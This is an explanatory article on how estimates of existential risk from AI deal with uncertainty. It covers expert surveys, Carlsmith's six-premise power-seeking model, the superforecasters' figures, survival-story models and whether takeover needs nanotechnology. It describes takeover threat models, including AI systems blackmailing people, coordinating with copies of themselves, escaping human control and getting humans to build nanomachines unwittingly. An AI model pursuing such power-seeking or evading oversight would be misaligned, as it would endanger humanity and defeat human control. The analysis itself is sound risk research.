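# How estimates of existential risk from AI handle uncertainty about technology and development paths

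## What an AI existential risk estimate says, and the kinds of uncertainty in it

An AI existential risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, including permanent loss of control over its future. Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies publish such estimates, often called "p(doom)", and their figures vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists guesses that range from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety).

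Much of that gap comes from disagreement about how and when advanced AI will arrive, which technologies an AI system would need to do irreversible harm, and how these things fit together. Molecular nanotechnology is a recurring example. Some accounts of an AI takeover rely on this proposed technology, in which machines would build products, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Many readers doubt that such machines are possible. But part of the gap arises because people are answering different questions.

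### Outcome, date and condition

Nobody can compare one "10%" with another without knowing which outcome each covers, by what date, and on what conditions.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which humanity could eventually recover, and "existential" for harm from which it could not. A disaster that killed 800 million people might leave civilization able to rebuild, while a permanent loss of control to AI systems could begin without mass death. The term "p(doom)" does not always make clear which outcomes it covers. Growiec and Prettner note that it typically refers to human extinction within this century, yet their own formula for it also counts permanent disempowerment. To be consistent, a person must give "extinction or permanent disempowerment" at least as high a probability as extinction alone,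 and a catastrophe before 2100 at least as high a probability as one before 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a sense of how much an estimate depends on its date and condition when the outcome stays fixed. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts to estimate the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

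| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, though both are consistent with the same opinions among the panelists. None of the six is an estimate of existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from the event the institute described.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguish probability as the frequency of an event in past observations from probability as a level of belief that the event will occur. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so a p(doom) can only be a credence, a person's degree of belief stated as a probability. A credence need not be arbitrary, because its holder should give reasons for it, which others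 can challenge, and revise it in light of new evidence.

A conditional probability, written P(C | T), is the probability of C on the supposition that T is true. If that supposition isn't stated, two people who agree on the relevant probabilities can appear to disagree. Suppose Ada and Ben both give a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100. Growiec and Prettner define this as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Ada and Ben also both give a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by that date if such AI arrives, and no chance if it does not. Ada reports the overall probability, 10%, while Ben takes the question to be about a world that has such AI and reports 20%.

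The law of total probability connects the two answers. It splits a probability across cases that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. With C for catastrophe and T for the arrival of transformative AI:

P(C) = P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T) = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.10

Ada reported P(C) and Ben reported P(C | T). Setting the risk from weaker AI systems to zero is also an assumption, which Growiec and Prettner share. Someone who put that risk at 2% would get 11% for P(C).

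Growiec and Prettner's formula makes the same point with more steps. They multiply the probability that transformative AI arrives (p₁), the probability that it then takes over key decisions (p₂), and the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃). They add a second path, on which the goals start out well but the system resists later correction (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

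If the probabilities of arrival, takeover, bad goals and resistance to correction are all 50%, the estimated existential risk is about 19%. If arrival is 100%, takeover and bad goals are 30% each, and resistance to correction is 50%, the estimate is about 20%. But if transformative AI does arrive, the first set of inputs gives a risk of 37.5%, while the second still gives about 20%. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs themselves to match public figures because, as far as they knew, nobody had asked experts for them.

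### How people arrive at a figure

Most estimates of existential risk from AI begin with someone's judgement. In a 2020 review, Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. The review predates the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, which multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities.

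The simplest method is intuition, in which one person considers everything they know and gives a number. Beard and colleagues rate this method poorly for handling uncertainty. Individuals tend to be overconfident. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how sure they are, but few of those who publish such numbers report having done it.

A survey pools many people's intuitions in the hope that individual errors cancel. But Beard and colleagues point out that group medians do not combine the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of transformative AI at 20%, 50% and 90%, and the probability of catastrophe if it arrives at 90%, 10% and 20% respectively. The medians are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's own two figures instead gives 18%, 5% and 18%, with a median of 18%. Beard and colleagues would like more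 use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and respond to one another's reasoning.

Researchers can estimate the risk from some hazards using a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. This works tolerably well for asteroid impacts, which have left a record. For AI, it is hard to choose the class. New technologies have not ended humanity, which suggests a low risk, but the estimate will be high if the comparison is with what happened to less capable species when humans arrived. The historical record doesn't show which comparison is appropriate.

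The remaining method is an explicit model, in which the analyst lists the conditions for a catastrophe, gives each a probability and calculates the overall risk. Other people can then see which inputs they disagree with, but the estimate may still be inaccurate. Beard and colleagues describe two groups who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza and got answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

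### How far apart the answers are

The most quoted survey is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organizers wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 15% (2,778 people) took part. To avoid a sample made up mostly of people already worried about AI, the organizers paid respondents and mentioned only the future of AI progress in the invitation. They assigned different versions of the extinction question at random, so fewer than half of the respondents saw any given wording.

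In one version of the question, which set no date or condition, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Two writers using the same data can therefore report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%.

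The range from 0% to 70% measures how much people disagree, not how uncertain each person is. A researcher who answered 5% may have been quite sure of it, or may have chosen it over 1% and 20% with little confidence.

Researchers concerned about AI may have been more likely to reply. However, AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Across the differently worded versions of the question, the medians were 5% or 10%. This is decent evidence that concerned researchers did not produce the headline number, though it doesn't show what the 85% who did not reply would have answered. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the figures as rough estimates. They are also three years old. A 2024 round followed, but its results had not been published when AI Impacts described the method in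 October 2025.

Later figures from other groups are hard to compare with these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience of an event at Harvard, surveyed before the event. The question was nearly the same, but with "unimpeded" added in parentheses. It is impossible to say how much that word contributed, because the audience had also chosen to attend, picked a range instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, after considerable progress in AI.

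Kauk put the 2023 question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. (The 10% happens to match the Forecasting Research Institute's median for 2100 under rapid progress, but that figure concerned the death of a tenth of humanity, by a set date, on a stated condition.)

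Agreement among the models' 241 answers is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts would be, because the answers are plainly not independent. Beard and colleagues explain that pooling judgements improves them only to the extent that they are independent. Developers train language models on overlapping text, which may well include this survey and its published results, and they shape the answers further in later training. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors in n answers have a correlation of r between each pair, averaging the answers reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. For 241 answers and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent answers.

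Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain if models are only repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are typically more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. Models also gave an upper limit 2.7 percentage points higher at their maximum reasoning setting than at a medium setting, while their best guess barely changed. Kauk accepts that more capable systems might be drawing on some knowledge of what they can do, but his data do not show this. Newer models also agree with one another more closely, but greater overlap in training text would explain that equally well. A proper test would exclude published estimates from the training text and check whether models still gave the 10% figure.

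### Parameter, structural and deep uncertainty

If people estimated the risk of the same outcome, by the same date and under the same conditions, they could compare their figures, but they would still be uncertain what number to give. Nanotechnology is used here as an example to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty that remain.

Suppose an analyst thinks that if an advanced AI system could build molecular nanotechnology, it would cause a catastrophe with probability 30%. She does not know whether the chance that the system could build it is nearer 10% or 50%. This is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of a quantity in a model. If nanotechnology is a prerequisite, meaning that the catastrophe cannot occur without it, her estimate of the risk is 30% of that chance, or somewhere between 3% and 15%.

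She may also doubt whether nanotechnology matters. She might think a system without it has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe by other means. The law of total probability then gives 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 25.5% if the chance of building nanotechnology is 10%, and 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 27.5% if it is 50%. Doubt about which variables belong in a model and how they combine is called structural uncertainty, and here it affects the estimate more than doubt about feasibility does. Raising the chance of building nanotechnology from 10% to 50% multiplies the estimate by five if nanotechnology is a prerequisite for catastrophe, but adds only two percentage points if other means exist.

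Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) drew this distinction in *Defining Uncertainty* for models used in policy advice. They describe model structure as uncertain when any one of several formulations might be a plausible picture of the system, or when none of them might be adequate. If the analyst's second doubt concerns only alternatives she has already thought of, a bigger model can handle it by adding a parameter for the probability of catastrophe without nanotechnology, which could be zero. But no added parameter can account for a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Walker and colleagues also warn that extra parameters can make a result more uncertain when there is too little data to estimate them. For AI catastrophe, there is no such data.

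If an equally well-informed colleague rejects both the analyst's range for nanotechnology and her view of whether it is needed, and neither can name an experiment, a body of data or a panel of experts that both would accept as settling the dispute, they face deep uncertainty. The original definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) for the research organization RAND. It covers situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right conceptual models, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still gives essentially the same three parts, and Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel likewise apply the term to doubt about model structure and to probabilities on which experts cannot agree. A probability estimate mainly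 involves the models and the probabilities, because whoever makes it has to define the outcome beforehand. Values also matter when people dispute whether some future, such as a comfortable one that AI systems run permanently, should count as a catastrophe.

Under deep uncertainty, an analyst can sincerely put the risk at 3% and her colleague at 25%, but they have no shared procedure for getting from those two numbers to one. AI Impacts defends asking for numbers anyway, arguing that every AI policy already relies on someone's guess and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than an unacknowledged one. Lempert and colleagues worry about what happens when a government tunes its policy to the best guess and that guess turns out to be wrong. They propose robust decision making instead, which means looking for actions that do reasonably well across a wide range of plausible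 futures.

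## Breaking the estimate into stated conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith built an explicit model of one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with goals nobody intended escape human control and take power. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and estimated the probability of this happening by 2070.

### Carlsmith's six premises

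The argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. Feasibility (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
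3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40%): this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
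6. Catastrophe (95%): that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

These probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent, as long as each one is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The probability that A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B | A), however closely A and B are connected, and the same rule extends to six claims. The 40% for disempowerment should therefore be its probability in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, not in the world as it is today.

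Carlsmith was least confident about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He expected developers to have little direct control over the goals of systems produced by machine learning, but he thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that tests would expose many problems before deployment. Disempowerment was uncertain because people might well contain systems that had done a trillion dollars of harm, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

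The 5% estimate assumes a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. Someone who is now sure they will be feasible by then can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to about 8%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new values for the premises, and many sets of values would fit. Doubling the figure for disempowerment to 80% gives about 10%, and so does raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. The new total therefore lacks the old one's main advantage, which was that critics could identify the step they disagreed with. The original estimate was also unstable, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

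### The superforecasters' figures

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and updated their answers. The table shows their median final forecasts, from May 2023, beside Carlsmith's original values. The "running product" in each row is the probability that every premise down to that row is true.

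| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the world would have all three of powerful AI systems, strong reasons to use them and a serious problem making them safe. Their estimates for the remaining conditions were lower than his, by a factor of 2.6 for high-impact failures, 8 for disempowerment and 2.4 for catastrophe. Those factors multiply to about 49, which outweighs the initial doubling and makes their overall estimate about 25 times smaller than Carlsmith's.

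The gap on the catastrophe premise differs from the others because whether permanent disempowerment would ruin humanity's prospects depends partly on what makes a future good. Forecasting skill does not help much with that question. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for this premise, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5%.

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the probability that all six premises are true, they answered 1%, not 0.2%. Carlsmith's 5% is therefore five times their estimate, not 25 times. Some of the difference between 0.2% and 1% may come from the problem with multiplying medians that Beard and colleagues describe.

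On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across intellectual work) by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, which implies a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by then and causes such a catastrophe by 2200. This is compatible with their 1% estimate for 2070, because it covers another 130 years and does not require the six premises. "The superforecasters' estimate" could therefore refer to at least three different numbers.

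Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' figures because the written reviews had not persuaded him and superforecasters have less of a proven record on questions this far ahead. Both are fair reasons not to adopt 1% outright, but neither is a reason to think 5% is right.

### The technologies behind disempowerment

The largest disagreement in the table, 40% against 5%, is also the hardest to interpret, because the disempowerment premise doesn't specify how AI systems would disempower humanity, so each estimate combines every possible way into one number. Carlsmith writes that a system might acquire money, hire or blackmail people, gain political influence, take over automated factories, or coordinate with copies of itself. It might also use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or develop new ones. He notes that developing new technology could take a long time, because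 some science needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments. He also allows that a system could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services.

Two people can therefore agree on that number while disagreeing about nearly all the assumptions behind it. Suppose one forecaster thinks an AI system has a 10% chance of being able to build molecular nanotechnology. She puts the chance of disempowerment at 41% if it can and 1% if it can't, so her overall estimate is 0.41 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 5%. A second forecaster puts the chance of disempowerment at 5% either way. If both learned that an AI system could build nanotechnology, the first would raise her estimate to 41% and the second would stay at 5%. We can't tell from the superforecasters' median or Carlsmith's 40% which of these views, or what mixture of them, it represents.

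This disagreement became public when the AI safety researcher Nate Soares reviewed the report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that an AI system could wipe out humanity with self-spreading nanomachines, and that the main obstacle to designing them is the quality of the system's thinking. In replies published alongside the review, Carlsmith said he found that stories of sudden takeover "get harder to tell" without nanotechnology and biotechnology, particularly if the system also lacks unlimited hacking ability. But he added that the largest source of danger might plausibly be methods nobody has thought of yet. He asked how Soares's confidence would change if there were a wider gap between AGI and an AI system that could make lethal nanotechnology. If the report had included a premise about that gap, readers could have answered the question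 for themselves.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers thought that the six-premise structure had pushed the estimate down. Carlsmith's report lists the mistakes that can make a chain of probabilities come out too low, known as the "multiple-stage fallacy". People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises were true. They may be reluctant to call anything very likely, in which case each extra premise lowers the product too far. The conclusion may also be true even if one of the premises is false.

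Soares gives a rule of thumb for the reluctance problem. If a cautious person puts about 50% on each of n steps, the total is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. The match is at most weak evidence for this, because Carlsmith's figures run from 40% to 95%, so he was not simply putting about 50% on every step, and someone who believed the risk was 5% would also give a total in that range.

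Soares also tried the exercise on himself. Using a three-premise version of the argument, he put 85% on feasibility, 95% on alignment difficulty and 95% on the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe, which gives 77%. With all six premises, he put 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which gives 69%. Dividing the argument into more premises lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was trying to avoid this. The superforecasters' answers suggest the same effect, since their product was a fifth of their direct estimate, but the problem with medians makes that harder to interpret.

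The criticism matters more for some premises than for others. Feasibility comes first, so there is no earlier premise to forget, and almost any story of AI takeover requires it. The worry that takeover could happen by other paths applies more to the premises on incentives and alignment difficulty. Carlsmith himself notes that researchers could build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or that someone could accidentally deploy a system that didn't look attractive. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

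Estimators can get the probability of disempowerment wrong if they forget to update on high-impact failures having already happened. Suppose humanity is equally likely to respond well or badly to early AI accidents. If it responds badly, there is a 90% chance of high-impact failures and, given those, a 70% chance of disempowerment. If it responds well, the chances are 40% and 10%. The simple averages are 65% and 40%, which are Carlsmith's figures. But once high-impact failures have happened, the probability of a bad response rises from 50% to 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%. The correct figure for disempowerment is then 0.69 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.10, about 52%, and the total for all six premises rises from 5.1% to 6.6%.

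These numbers are invented, and Carlsmith may have already made the adjustment. Soares thinks the connection is far tighter, and that very few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy for this view and had been thinking about revising the disempowerment figure. Raising the probability of the catastrophe premise from 95% to 100% would only increase the total from 5.1% to 5.4%.

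Carlsmith also defends using several premises on more general grounds: some conclusions need many things to go a certain way, and squeezing them into one or two premises can hide that. To estimate the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack, for example, you ought to multiply the probabilities. Doing this well requires finding the divisions an argument actually has. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has about three: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve it. He also doubts that the scenarios his premises leave out account for anything near half of the risk.

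His report includes a three-premise version with values of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He acknowledges that this is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, since he was trying to keep his answers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps.

There is also a bias toward overestimating the risk. A detailed story about the future feels more believable than it should, and Carlsmith had a background sense that such visions are generally wrong. The people he discussed AI risk with most were also heavily selected for being worried about it. Nobody has measured the bias in either direction for estimates like this one, so a reader has no principled way to correct for the multiple-stage fallacy by, say, doubling the answer.

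### Conditions for survival

A deeper objection is that Carlsmith should have listed the conditions for survival. He lists the conditions for catastrophe instead, so every other outcome counts as survival. Soares sketches an argument of the other kind, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which results in a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

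That is close to the 77% Soares reached from his own premises, but only by coincidence. He says the survival figures are not his own. He uses them to show how the same cautious habits produce a high risk estimate when survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right.

Carlsmith answered that the estimate depends almost entirely on whether all three conditions are necessary. Researchers who weren't especially competent might still solve an easy version of the problem, or humanity might need less than 20 years. If there were a 20% chance of surviving even when at least one condition failed, overall survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.20 = 38%, and the risk would drop from 77.5% to 62%.

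Another reviewer thought the framing led people to overlook how many organizations might build dangerous AI. Lasting safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys a system that can take over, which readers of Carlsmith's premises can easily miss if they ask only whether a particular system would do so. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of a disastrous deployment, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This reviewer's own values for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. Carlsmith agreed that lasting safety of this kind matters. He resisted a broader suggestion to estimate the chance of a good future, because that would bring in human misuse of AI, risks unrelated to AI, and much else outside his subject.

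Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build a full estimate around survival, but they take the opposite view from Soares of how the conditions combine. In their model humanity survives if any one of four protections holds:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so powerful.
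- Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. The analyst estimates the chance that each protection fails, supposing that the ones before it have failed, and multiplies. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people. Written as chances of failure, their examples are:

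| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

These totals are correct, but two other figures in the paper are not. The paper puts the risk between roughly 24% and 81% for a person who gives each protection a 5% to 25% chance of working. The lower end should be 0.75⁴, or 32%, because there are four protections, and 24% is the result for five. The paper also puts the strong optimist's chance of survival at 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ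 by a factor of about three.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% on any reasonable view. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity. To keep the risk to 5%, a person must then give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of saving humanity if the plateaus fail. They consider this a strong commitment, but it isn't obviously one, because a 50% chance for alignment, and a 50% chance for oversight if alignment fails, together give 75%. The 80% is harder to defend, because their estimate covers a few thousand years and a ban or a scientific barrier would have to last that long. Someone who gave the plateaus a 50% chance would need to give alignment or oversight a 90% chance.

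Although the paper is about survival, its arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's. Several things must all go wrong, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is Soares's 1 in 2ⁿ with four steps, so the multiple-stage fallacy applies here too. If one cause, such as reckless competition between developers, would defeat several protections at once, anyone who doesn't account for it will underestimate the risk.

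This model and Soares's sketch differ on whether the conditions for survival can substitute for one another. If there are three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, the risk is 87.5% if humanity needs all of them and 12.5% if any one is enough. The uncertainty here is structural, so better estimates of the individual conditions would not resolve it. The dispute is over whether, for instance, a technically easy alignment problem would be enough to save humanity, or whether time and competent researchers would also be needed. Neither structure is likely to be right for every condition. An aligned AI system doesn't need a research ban to be safe, but alignment research probably needs time.

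A list of protections can also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that humanity might survive in a way the four don't cover, for example if there are many powerful AI systems and the aligned ones restrain the rest. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story and agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. If there were a 30% chance of surviving some other way after all four protections had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 4.4%.

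They doubt that the overestimate is large, and compare estimating the risk to predicting whether a friend will come to a party, where a short list covers most of the reasons for staying away. But people know those reasons because they have been to many parties, and nobody has comparable experience with civilizations and advanced AI.

Carlsmith's total and a survival-stories total estimate different risks, so they can't serve as a floor and a ceiling for the same probability. Carlsmith's covers only power-seeking AI in the period to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues' covers thousands of years and includes destruction by terrorists using AI, but it excludes futures in which AI systems hold political control while people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Any such bound is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it.

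Like Carlsmith's model, the survival model leaves the choice of technology open. In a preprint of the paper, Cappelen and colleagues set aside the relative likelihood of destruction by military weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. Under their definition, however, an AI system is "extremely powerful" only if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. A person who thinks that takeover requires nanotechnology, and that nanotechnology is impossible, should therefore put a high probability on a technical plateau, even if AI systems come to outperform humans at everything else. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that millions of merely human-level AI systems in control of much of the economy and its weapons could be enough. A person who agrees with them has much less reason to expect a plateau to protect humanity.

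## Whether an AI takeover needs nanotechnology

Many people dismiss the idea of an AI takeover because killer nanobots sound absurd to them. Whether they are right depends on three claims that people often treat as one: that molecular nanotechnology is possible, that an AI system could develop it quickly with little experimentation, and that a takeover requires it. Proving such machines impossible would not show whether an AI system could take over without them, and someone who thinks they are possible may still expect an AI system to need 50 years to build one.

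### Drexler's proposal and Yudkowsky's scenario

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in a 1991 thesis. Chemists normally mix reactive substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which machines would hold molecules in exact positions and push them together so that each bond forms where the designer wants it. Tiny belts, gears and arms would make up a "nanofactory". If it could build almost anything, it could also build a copy of itself, and if each nanofactory took a day to do so, one would become about a billion in 30 days.

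Most designs use diamondoid. Chemists use the word for a family of small hydrocarbon cages related to diamond, but supporters of Drexler's idea extend it to almost any very stiff solid. Stiffness lets a machine put an atom in the same place every time. A floppy machine would work more like a living cell, in which parts drift, many steps fail, and other machinery has to repair the errors.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contains the best-known scenario. An AI system designs biological molecules and gets people to make them without knowing what they are for. The molecules form a crude nanofactory, which builds better machines. These copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) to find a better plan than he can. If even his plan would work,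 he argues, humanity loses. He uses nanotechnology because he thinks detailed physical analysis already shows that very capable nanomachines are attainable.

Nanotechnology would also solve several problems at once for an attacking AI system, as listed in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Nobody would see the machines coming or have time to fight back, and afterwards the AI system would have its own power supply and computing hardware. Conventional robots would be much slower and much easier to detect.

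### Whether it is possible

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reviews the research. The main attempt to build Drexler's machines was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to finish three of their four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s, before anyone in it had placed even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

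One of the group's papers shows why such a small step is hard. The researchers simulated a tool meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. The atoms bond to the surface readily, but they also stay bonded to the tool, and pulling the tool away takes less energy if the atoms come with it. In the simulations, a tool tipped with germanium left the carbon behind about one time in five, and one tipped with silicon never did. Tools that touched each other could also fuse. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. Titotal found this surprising but did not feel able to assess it.

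Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticized Drexler's proposals, joined the project to try to settle the matter by experiment. His team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of its surface. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether the carbon stayed where the tool put it. The team then moved to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and got a tiny mechanical switch to work.

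Researchers have had more success with related tasks. In 1990 an IBM team slid xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's initials, and in 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up, moves and releases a cargo molecule, although changes in acidity drive it. Others have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one group used a DNA device against tumours in mice. None of these devices can build a copy of itself. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a probe to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure atom by atom.

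Bacteria show that a molecular machine can copy itself from common materials, and algae do so using sunlight. The open question is how far a designed machine could improve on them. Yudkowsky has argued that the improvement could be large, because weak forces hold much of flesh together while strong bonds run all the way through diamond. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* objects that "strength" covers several properties. For instance, a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of proteins, and a block of badly fused diamond crystals could crumble like sand. This objection weakens the comparison with diamond more than the case for danger, since a machine doesn't have to be harder than flesh to harm people.

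In a published exchange, titotal and a critic of the review compared their credences that a general-purpose diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle. The critic gave about 80%, and titotal gave 0% to 10%. When they allowed any material, both gave about 95%, though they may have had different machines in mind. The critic meant something dramatically more capable than ordinary life, while titotal meant something more impressive than bacteria and had no idea how much more. If an estimate includes a probability that "nanotechnology is possible", the same person could therefore supply 5% or 95%, depending on how the analyst defines the machine.

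### How quickly an AI system could develop it

At the current rate of research, titotal guesses that Drexler's nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they ever arrive. Enthusiasts' past predictions were far too early. In 1995 Drexler's rough estimate was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest. But forecasts of human progress are only indirectly relevant to Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns an AI system that thinks much better and faster than people do.

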